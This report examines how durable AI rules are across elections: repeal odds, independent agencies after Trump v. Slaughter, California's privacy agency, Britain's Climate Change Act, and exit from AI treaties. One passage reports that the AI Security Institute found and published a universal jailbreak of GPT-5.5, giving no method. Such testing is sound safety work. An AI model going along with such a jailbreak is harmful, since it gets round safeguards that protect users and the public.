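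If an AI bill has a 25% chance of passing in each two-year term of Congress, the average wait is 1/0.25 = 4 terms, or eight years, counting the term in which it passes. The chance that it still has not passed after four terms is 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

If Congress had a 5% chance of repealing a law each year after enacting it, the law would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of lasting ten years and would last 20 years on average. If the yearly chance of repeal were 10%, the law's chance of lasting ten years would fall to about 35%.

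These figures are illustrations and depend on strong assumptions. The calculation keeps the chances of passage and repeal constant, so a bill that has failed six times is as likely to pass as a new one, and a law with millions of beneficiaries is as easy to repeal as one that took effect yesterday. It also leaves out amendments, court rulings and officials who do not enforce the law.

The same assumptions give an estimate of how much it matters whether the bill passes now. Suppose that sponsors keep trying if it fails, and that after a repeal they start again with the same 25% chance each term. A repeal risk of 5% a year is about 9.75% over a two-year term. If the bill passes today, the law is initially 100 percentage points more likely to be in force than if the bill fails. Each term, that gap is multiplied by 1 − 0.25 − 0.0975, or 0.6525. It is about 12 percentage points after ten years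 and little more than one point after 20.

Freitas-Groff found a gap of more than 40 points after 20 years. If the chances of passage and repeal were constant, they would have to add up to less than 9% per two-year term to leave a gap of 40 points. The assumed repeal risk alone is higher than that, so constant chances of the assumed size cannot describe state referendums. At a repeal risk of 5% a year, fewer than one law in a hundred would last a century without interruption.

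### Do these findings apply to AI laws?

A law that passes now, or one that is defeated, could make a difference for decades if attention to AI fades, but neither result is likely to be final if attention stays high. So far it has stayed high, both among voters in the November exit polls and among legislators. Industry is also well organized. Opponents usually lose interest after a vote, but business groups began lobbying to change Colorado's act as soon as Polis signed it.

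The same attention helps supporters recover from defeats. Congress passed the Take It Down Act months after letting it lapse, and South Korea's new legislature took only seven months to pass an AI law. Freitas-Groff's estimate of 40 points is therefore probably too high for the most prominent AI rules, though it may fit obscure ones better. For example, the federal inventory of AI uses has survived two changes of president, and few people outside government have tried to end it.

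Research suggests that Congress would be more likely to amend a federal law passed in 2027 than to repeal it. The law would need the support of a Democratic Congress and probably a Republican president, and Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress amends laws passed under divided government sooner. Repeal looks less likely in the near term because so many people would have to agree to it. The risk of repeal would be greater if Republicans lost power for a long time and then returned united against the law.

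Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States, and most of it concerns subjects that change more slowly than AI. A tax or a voting rule can work much the same way for fifty years. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law could stay in force for decades without covering them.

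## Can an independent agency or a standing mandate protect AI rules from elections?

An AI law can remain in force for decades and still achieve little if officials stop trying to enforce it. Legislators worried about this have often given the job to an independent agency. The US Supreme Court largely ended that option in the United States on June 29, 2026, when it ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies that enforce the law against private parties. Britain's Parliament could still create an independent AI regulator but so far has not.

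### The parts of independence

Agency independence consists of several protections that legislators can grant separately. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, compared the statutes of the American agencies usually called independent and found no feature that all of them shared, not even removal protection.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had most of the usual features of an independent agency until 2026. Its *removal protection* allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", not over a policy disagreement.

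Its five commissioners also serve *staggered terms* of seven years, which end at different times, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Staggering delays a new president's control but does not prevent it. Suppose an AI commission has five members with five-year terms, one ending each year, and a new president inherits three opponents. The president needs only one of their seats to open, which happens by the third year even if the two friendly members' terms end first.

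A *party balance* rule limits how many members may come from one party, and the FTC's limit is three. The minority members cannot win a vote alone, but they see the agency's documents and can object in public.

*Own funding* means money that does not depend on a yearly vote in the legislature. It is of little use to an agency whose head does not want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In early 2025 the bureau's new acting director declined to ask for the next payment, and later that year Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

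The last part is *rule-making power*. An agency that can write binding rules can keep a law up to date without going back to the legislature, but it can also use that power to weaken the rules.

Even with its protections, the FTC could not have kept its old policies for long after the 2024 election. Trump inherited three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the old one, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as departing chairs customarily do. Her resignation let him nominate a third Republican, and with the Senate's consent he would have had a Republican majority without dismissing anybody.

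### Do protected agencies live longer?

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the common belief that government agencies never die by following more than 400 US federal agencies created from 1946 onward. He found that 62% had ended by 1997. Political turnover was one of the main causes, because an agency was more likely to be terminated once its opponents gained power. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, but he began with established agencies, many of which had probably already survived their riskiest years.

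In a second study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that agencies Congress had insulated from the president lasted longer than others. Lewis considers this a mixed result because it leaves each president unable to direct a larger share of the government.

The comparison may overstate the effect of insulation. Congress chooses which agencies to insulate, and it may choose the ones with the strongest support, which would probably have lasted anyway. An agency can also survive while its policies change completely, as the FTC's did in 2025.

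Lewis later became more skeptical about what insulation achieves. In *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis (2023) examined whether independent agencies deliver the expertise, insulation from politics and stable policy expected of them. Using surveys of senior federal officials from 2014 and 2020, they found that these agencies were not especially expert or influential. An AI regulator would need expertise and influence more than most agencies, because it would be arguing about test results with companies that know their own models far better than it does.

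Lewis's 2004 results also come from a period when courts upheld removal protection for agencies like the FTC, and that period is over.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision that ruled against Franklin Roosevelt's firing of an FTC commissioner. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and so not part of the president's executive power.

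In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts argued from the Constitution's text that all executive power belongs to one president, and that officials who use it act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them. He identified three kinds of executive power at the FTC: writing rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies within the agency, and suing in federal court. The kind of AI regulator that safety groups want would have all three.

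Slaughter replied that Congress had given such agencies their powers on the understanding that they would be independent. Roberts answered that this was "precisely the problem", because Congress could not rely on a power it never had. The three dissenting justices saw no clear rule about removal in the Constitution or its early history, and warned that the ruling would unsettle more than a century of law. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, thought the ruling's language was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

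On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court protected the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. The Fed's governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to answer the charge before any removal. The majority did not decide whether Trump has sufficient cause to remove her.

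The majority justified the exception by tracing the Federal Reserve back to the national bank created by the First Congress, whose directors answered to private shareholders. AI regulation has no comparable precedent from the 1790s. Congress also cannot extend the Federal Reserve's protection to AI rules by making it the AI regulator. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) quotes the Court as ruling out new regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

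### What Congress can still give an AI regulator

The table shows how the rulings would apply to a regulator that writes AI rules and enforces them against developers. It draws partly on the options for Congress in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

| Protection | Can Congress give it? | What it is worth now |
|---|---|---|
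| Removal only for cause | Almost certainly not | Nothing that a court would enforce |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Yes | The president can end any term early |
| Party balance | The Court did not rule on it | The president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
| Senate approval of members | Yes | Senators can refuse a replacement |
| Minimum attendance or a supermajority vote | Apparently | It blocks hasty repeals, but also new rules and penalties |
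| Own funding | Yes | It guards against Congress, not against an unwilling agency head |
| Required procedures, such as public comment | Yes | Repeal takes longer, and courts can review it |

Supermajority voting is the strongest remaining safeguard. If four of five members had to approve any change, a president's three allies could not repeal a safety rule without winning over an opponent. But if the president dismissed both opponents, the remaining three could not act at all. The old rules would stay in force, but nobody could fine a company for breaking them. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) warns businesses about delays when removals leave an agency with too few members to act.

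The default in the statute would determine what happens during a deadlock. If developers needed the regulator's approval before releasing a model, a deadlocked commission would keep new models off the market, and a president who wanted them released would have to fill the seats. If developers could release a model unless the regulator objected, a deadlocked commission couldn't block any release, and a president who disliked regulation would have good reason to leave the seats empty. Legislators who want a durable rule should probably pay more attention to this default than to the length of members' terms.

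The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, such as a chief examiner who reports to a commission. It accepted that some public bodies do not use executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. The law firm Gibson Dunn says agencies within the legislative branch may also fall outside the ruling. One model is GAO, Congress's audit office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. A similar office could examine AI developers' safety claims and publish its findings, but it could not fine anyone or stop a release.

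The ruling also makes it riskier to give a regulator strong powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that if Congress later wanted to reduce an agency's powers, the president would probably veto the bill, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. A power to halt dangerous models would therefore be very hard to take away from a president who misused it, for example by halting only the models of companies he disliked.

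Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a five-member AI commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could make the commission independent. Failing that, he suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, and the next president would not have made it. It might hold for a while if breaking it were embarrassing, but companies have reason to doubt such promises about future policy.

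Others would move the work partly outside government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reported in July that industry and the administration might agree on a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects that the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official, whom the president could fire. He raises the same objection to the office that Senate leader John Thune has proposed. The president could also fire the Commerce Department official who would do the job under the FRONTIER Act.

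Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes a private board to write safety standards and a profession of auditors to check that developers meet them. His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and industry heavily influenced the committee. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), refused to recognize the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the committee's members became full-time and gave up their ties to firms, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

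A new president could not dismiss the members of such a board, and a standard that many countries had adopted would not disappear after one election. But accounting standards bind companies because governments enforce them, and in the United States the enforcing agency is the SEC, whose members the president can probably now dismiss. The accounting board also took 28 years to separate itself from the industry, under pressure from a strong regulator of a kind that AI does not have.

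### Two institutes without a statute

The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and neither legislature has given its institute a legal basis. The American one began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has existed since 1901 and does have a statute. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names without needing a legislative vote. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

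Both institutes have nevertheless outlived the governments that created them. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In November 2026, Andy Burnham told members of Parliament that Sunak deserved credit for it and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Officials who test models without imposing requirements attract little opposition, and a government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to keep them.

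The institutes lack power over companies. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a Commons committee found the British institute could not get access to some developers' models before release, despite what the companies had agreed at a summit the previous November. Access has improved since then. Although OpenAI was free to refuse, it gave the institute its GPT-5.5 model before launch, Gadinis notes, and the testers found and published a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around the model's safeguards on almost any subject.

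The lack of a statute also affects what the public learns. On November 29, 2026, the institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham read parts of the letter to the committee and promised to publish the rest. He could have kept it private, because no law requires the institute to report to Parliament.

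### The regulator that a Commons committee wants

Two parliamentary committees have asked for a body with more authority. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new AI law. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said a single AI regulator should set policy and have the "teeth" to enforce it. On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own proposals and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. A regulator that closed those gaps would differ from the present institute in the following main ways.

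| Subject | AI Security Institute now | A regulator that closed the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement with each company | By legal right |
| Safety claims | Tests what companies choose to share | Would require independent checks and evidence before release |
| Models that companies use internally | No control | Could set rules for training, internal use and containment |
| Incidents | Companies decide whether to tell it | Would receive compulsory reports |
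| A dangerous model | Can warn ministers and the public | Could restrict it or halt its deployment |

The committee also wants a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which a regulator could apply to risks that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law. But its members think the government, answering to Parliament, rather than experts, must decide which risks society should accept.

Parliament faces no British equivalent of *Slaughter*, so it could give the regulator's leaders fixed terms and protection from removal, but it could also repeal either by a simple majority. Ministers can also push out a regulator's leader without changing the law. In January 2025 they pressed Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the competition authority, to step down because they wanted more focus on economic growth, and replaced him with a former Amazon executive.

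A statute would still have given the AI Security Institute some protection. When Burnham abolished the technology department in July 2026, he could move the institute by announcement, but Ofcom's duties under the Online Safety Act did not change because Parliament had written them into law. The commission proposed in Canada's Bill C-34 would have the same protection. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, but it too enforces duties that the Commission cannot abolish alone.

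### California's privacy agency

California voters can provide another kind of protection by passing a law themselves. The state constitution bars legislators from amending such a law unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change. Whoever drafts a measure can therefore decide how hard it will be to amend. Proposition 22, a 2020 measure on drivers for ride-hailing apps, requires a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature for most amendments, which makes it almost impossible to change without voter approval.

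Voters also passed Proposition 24 that November, with about 56% of the vote. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, promoted it because he feared that legislators would weaken an earlier privacy law under pressure from business. The measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency and guarantees it at least $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. Legislators can amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy.

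The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. Whoever appointed a member can dismiss that member at any time and for any reason. The board is independent because no single politician controls a majority of its seats.

Proposition 24 also required the agency to write rules on automated decisions, which gave California a way to regulate some uses of AI without a new bill. The agency's early drafts were broad, covering software that merely helped a person make an important decision and some advertising based on people's behavior. Business groups objected to the cost, and several legislators complained that the agency was exceeding its authority. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board to urge restraint. Mactaggart, by then a board member, had also said the drafts went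 too far.

The board narrowed the rules in May and adopted them in July. They now cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but not behavioral advertising. According to CalMatters, the agency expected the narrower rules to exempt about 90% of the businesses the earlier version covered. Companies must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's rewritten act takes effect.

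The ballot measure thus protected the agency's existence, budget and statutory purpose, but not its choices. The board had the discretion to write weaker rules, so nobody needed to amend Proposition 24 to narrow them. If the measure had specified which automated decisions it covered, the governor's letter would have mattered much less. But legislators would then have had difficulty loosening a definition written in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Passing a law by ballot measure also doesn't protect it from Congress, which can override a law passed by California's voters as easily as one passed by its legislature.

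### The Climate Change Act and its committee

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 binds future governments to standing duties and has a permanent committee monitor whether they meet them. Gordon Brown's Labour government passed it with Conservative support, and only a handful of members of Parliament voted against it. The act set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions 80% by 2050, which Theresa May's Conservative government tightened to net zero in 2019. Ministers must also set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance.

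The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, advises on each carbon budget and reports to Parliament on progress every year. Ministers do not have to follow its advice, but they must reply to its reports and explain why if they set a budget at a different level from the one it recommends. The duties are enforceable in court, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful. Campaign groups brought both cases, so enforcement did not depend on ministers.

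Ministers can still neglect the committee. When its chair, Lord Deben, left in 2023, an interim chair filled the post for about two years, under governments of both parties. The committee kept publishing the reports that the act requires.

The larger threat came after the parties stopped agreeing. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election, which May called a "catastrophic mistake". Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, also wants to abandon net zero. The act has no legal protection against repeal, so a government with a Commons majority could remove it in a single session.

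By the time of Badenoch's pledge, the act had lasted 17 years and survived two changes of governing party. The broad agreement behind it explains much of that, but the act also made it hard to retreat unnoticed, because a government that wanted to do less had to publish plans, answer the committee and defend itself in court. Labour could postpone its promised AI bill without any similar duty to explain itself.

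The carbon budgets would be hard to copy for AI. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but the risk from a model has no accepted unit, and a limit set twelve years ahead would be out of date long before it applied. The reporting duties would be easier to copy. A statute could require the AI Security Institute to publish a yearly assessment of the most capable models, and require ministers to reply within a fixed period.

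### Capture and accountability

Critics of independent agencies make two main complaints. One is *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI regulation, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Protecting a regulator from politicians does not prevent capture, and could make it worse if ministers can no longer dismiss a regulator who has become too friendly with the companies.

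Regulatory capture is especially likely in AI because most of the people who understand the largest models work for their developers or hope to. Burnham's principles came partly from conversations with the leading laboratories, and he suggested that independent experts might work inside them. These experts would see much more than outsiders do, but they would depend on the laboratories' goodwill. Funding a regulator raises a similar problem. Sunstein tentatively suggests that the law might require AI companies to pay for the commission. A compulsory levy at a fixed rate would protect the regulator from budget cuts without letting companies bargain over how much they pay, but a regulator that depended on the levy might still hesitate to halt a large contributor's products.

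The present voluntary arrangements are probably worse in this respect. A body that needs the companies' permission to see their models has to stay on good terms with them, and British officials already worry about losing early access if ministers pass a strict law. With a legal right of access, testers could publish an embarrassing result without worrying about losing access to the next model.

The other complaint is that voters cannot remove independent officials. Roberts relied on it in *Slaughter*, arguing that when power is exercised badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that insulating an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. The complaint about voters is a strong one for AI. If Congress had created a fully protected commission in 2025, Trump would have appointed its first members, and some could have blocked stricter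 rules for years after voters elected a Congress that wanted such rules.

However, voters can hold a president responsible for AI policy only if they know what the models can do and whether companies are following the rules. Protecting the officials who find this out is easier to justify than protecting those who decide what to do about it. The Commons committee makes a similar distinction by leaving the government to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Climate Change Act does too, by having a committee advise the ministers who make the decisions.

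A body with only this narrower role also has the best chance of keeping its removal protection in the United States, because the Court distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. It might lose that protection if it could force developers to hand over their test results. The Court wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a compulsory demand for documents might count. A body that could only request the results would be on safer legal ground, but it would need the companies' permission, as the British institute does now.

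## Do treaties bind later governments on AI?

Any legislature can repeal the statute that established its AI regulator. A treaty is a promise to other governments, so breaking it may have consequences abroad as well as at home. The first binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on September 5, 2024, but it was still not in force more than two years later.

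### How a treaty gains force

A government joins a treaty in steps. Its officials negotiate a text, and a minister or ambassador signs it to show that the state intends to join. The state normally commits itself only by *ratification*, a formal notice of consent that usually follows approval at home. The treaty *enters into force* once enough states have ratified it, but may still have little effect inside a country until the legislature acts. Many American treaties need a separate law before judges can enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

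After an election, a new government may stop negotiating, refuse to sign, or leave a signed treaty unratified. In the United States, a third of the Senate plus one can block a treaty the president supports, and the president can decline to ratify a treaty even if the Senate consents.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" unless it has made clear that it will not join. Lawyers disagree about how much this requires. Some hold that the United States must comply with at least the core terms of what it signs. *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (2007) argues that such a broad duty conflicts with the constitutional process for making treaties, and that the convention's drafters meant something narrower.

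A new government can end even this limited duty with a letter. On December 31, 2000, three weeks before Bill Clinton left office, his administration signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court. In May 2002 George W. Bush's administration notified the United Nations that the United States would not join.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The convention mainly concerns AI used by public authorities, or by private bodies acting for them. According to the Council of Europe, governments must ensure that this use respects principles such as equality, privacy and accountability. People affected by a system must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to challenge the system's decisions. They must also be told when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must keep assessing the risks to human rights and democracy, and their authorities must be able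 to ban or suspend particular uses.

The duties are looser for private companies. A government can apply the convention's rules to them directly or choose other measures. It doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and the convention excludes national defense and most research and development. None of the duties the Council lists would require a frontier developer to report its safety tests.

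Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. By October 23, 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, at a Council ceremony in Moldova on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026). Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still needed.

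Elections cannot explain all of this delay. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, but 15 of the Council of Europe's other 19 members have. Any three of those 15 could provide the member ratifications the treaty still needs, and some have had more than two years to do so. A government can sign with little effort, but it may have to check or change its own laws before it ratifies.

Canada signed the convention on February 11, 2025, five weeks after prorogation ended the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which might have implemented part of it for private companies. The government could sign while Parliament was prorogued because signing needed no vote. Canada has not ratified the convention either.

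Joe Biden's administration signed the convention for the United States two months before the 2024 election. The United States was still on the Dutch list as a signatory 21 months after Trump's second inauguration, and his administration has little reason to withdraw a signature that requires so little. Unlike a bill in Congress, a signature does not lapse at the end of a term, so a later president could ask the Senate to approve the convention without signing it again. Until then, the convention will have almost no effect on American policy.

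Ratification has not constrained the EU much either. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. Little more than two months later, an EU amendment postponing the Act's high-risk duties came into force. The convention was not in force, so the EU broke no duty under it, and the text is general enough that it might have allowed the delay anyway. EU law also rests on treaties, but those treaties created institutions that can make and enforce laws. The Framework Convention instead creates a conference of its parties, which can review how governments carry it out and make recommendations.

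### How a state leaves

A state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that if the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention bars a state from leaving without the others' consent unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that leaves on either of these grounds must give 12 months' notice.

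North Korea tested this rule in 1997 by trying to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not leave, because the rights belong to the people living in a country and a change of government cannot take them away. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee, but remaining a party has not made it respect those rights.

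Most treaties have an exit clause. Random samples have put the share at 60% and 70%. The usual clause lets a state leave on six or 12 months' notice without giving reasons. The state must comply with the treaty during the notice period, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed as a party. Arms control treaties often require a state to explain what "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but they generally let that state decide whether events meet that standard.

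Some treaties still have effects after a state leaves. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for another 10, 15 or 20 years. An AI treaty could copy this, for example by keeping reporting duties in force for models that companies trained before the exit. The Framework Convention has no such provision for AI systems. Its Article 35 lets a party give notice at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. If the United States had joined, a president who gave notice on inauguration day could take the country out on May 1.

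International law lets each country decide who may give notice that it is leaving a treaty. In the United States, the common view is that the president can do so alone. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could begin leaving the EU, because leaving would change rights in domestic law. A treaty may therefore be harder to leave once a legislature has created domestic rights based on it.

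States leave treaties far less often than they ratify them. Helfer studied 5,416 multilateral agreements and found that states withdrew 1,546 times between 1945 and 2004, but from only 191 of the agreements (3.5%). Those 191 averaged about eight withdrawals each, so exits cluster in a few treaties that members came to dislike. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington thesis, counts more than 4,800 withdrawals from 1919 to 2019. States left economic, labor and environmental treaties more often than security ones.

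### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how a country's international commitments can change with elections. Barack Obama brought the United States into it without asking the Senate, where he had no prospect of a two-thirds majority. A party must wait three years after joining before it can give notice of withdrawal, and the notice takes effect a year later.

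| Date | What happened | President |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2016 | The United States formally accepted the agreement | Obama |
| November 4, 2016 | The agreement entered into force | Obama |
| June 1, 2017 | Trump announced that the country would leave | Trump |
| November 4, 2019 | The administration gave notice, on the first day it could | Trump |
| November 4, 2020 | The exit took effect, one day after the election | Trump |
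| January 20, 2021 | Biden accepted the agreement again, with effect from February 19 | Biden |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump ordered a second withdrawal; notice followed a week later | Trump |
| January 27, 2026 | The second exit took effect | Trump |

The exit clause kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term but only a year of his second, because his predecessors joined at different points in their terms. Obama's three-year bar on withdrawal began four days before the 2016 election, so it ran almost entirely under Trump. Biden's began a month into his own presidency and ended in February 2024, well before Trump returned. Such a waiting period protects a late decision better than an early one, whereas the Congressional Review Act makes late regulations easier to overturn.

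The clause protected membership much better than it protected climate policy. The agreement lets each country set its own emissions target and has no penalty for missing it. Trump could therefore begin dismantling Obama's climate rules in 2017 while the United States was still a party. Other governments stayed in, and many publicly repeated their commitments.

Senate approval might not have prevented the withdrawals. Trump also left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, both of which the Senate had approved.

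### Do treaties outlast other agreements?

However, Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that agreements that go through the Senate generally last longer than *executive agreements*, which a president concludes without a two-thirds Senate vote. Congress authorizes most executive agreements by ordinary law, often years in advance. Both bind the country equally under international law.

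The data came from the State Department's yearly list of agreements in force. It included 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, of which only 5% were treaties. If an agreement disappeared from the list, Nyarko counted it as having ended, as 20% did. Nyarko then used survival analysis, the method that Ragusa and Birkhead applied to repeals. The main model has the form

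*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · e^(*βT* + other factors).

Here *h*(*t*) is the risk that an agreement ends in year *t* if it has lasted until then, and *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk for that year. *T* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, so a negative *β* means treaties have a lower risk of ending. The other factors include the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate.

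Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15% chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. A difference remained after Nyarko excluded the shortest-lived tenth of agreements, in case presidents had made those without authority from Congress.

Nyarko argues that winning over the Senate requires a lot of political effort, so presidents do it only for promises they take seriously. If so, treaties should outlast executive agreements by a wider margin when the president's party is weak in the Senate. The estimates are consistent with this. A treaty's risk of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's when the president had little support there (*β* = −1.315) and 31% when support was stronger (*β* = −1.171). The difference is small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because presidents needed votes from both parties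 for a treaty throughout the period.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many executive agreements end because the parties planned it. For example, the United States made a series of short food aid agreements with Taiwan and changed the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of each as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Among the 76 agreements involving the United States in Koremenos's sample, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end.

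This is a serious problem for Nyarko's estimate, because planned endings could account for much of the difference. Selection may also contribute, since an agreement that can win two-thirds of the Senate already has support in both parties and might have lasted as an executive agreement too.

Koremenos adds that a treaty can last because it requires very little. US membership in the convention against racial discrimination is indefinite, but Koremenos argues that the temporary coffee agreements of the Cold War required the country to change its behavior more, because it gave up some of its free-market principles to help keep coffee prices stable. The Framework Convention could also last for decades simply because it requires very little.

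### What does leaving cost?

People who expect treaties to restrain later governments argue that leaving one damages a state's relations with the remaining members. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, tested this on multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, a period with 74,255 ratifications and only 572 unilateral exits. Because one departure makes others more likely, Schmidt looked only at the first exit from each of the 222 treaties that lost a member, and compared how readily the treaty's members and non-members made other agreements with the departing state before and after it left.

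In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state. Non-members showed no similar change. The effect was larger for prominent exits, and it extended to agreements on unrelated subjects only when the state had left a security or economic treaty.

The opposing view is that treaties only record what governments already want. States promise to do what suits them and leave when their interests or leaders change. On this view, a new leader causes both the exit and the loss of cooperation, and the treaty makes no difference.

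Schmidt's comparison partly answers this objection, since a general retreat from international cooperation should have affected non-members too. It does not rule out the possibility that a government turns against a particular group of countries and leaves their treaty as a result. A fall of 7.9% is also unlikely to deter a president who campaigned on leaving, especially one who wants fewer international agreements.

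Treaties probably make it harder for later governments to reverse course, but how much harder depends on the subject. A state that left the Framework Convention would mostly affect people within its own borders, so other governments would have little reason to retaliate. If it left a treaty limiting military AI, it would directly endanger its rivals. Such a treaty would probably be harder to leave than the Framework Convention, but also much harder to negotiate.

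A strict exit clause is not an obvious remedy for withdrawal. Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that easy exit encourages more states to join and may let them promise more. States that leave can also return. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, though neither body's founding treaty had an exit clause. All of them returned within a few years.

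### The US–China talks and the Geneva decision

The most important AI diplomacy of late 2026 has not produced a text to sign. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement.

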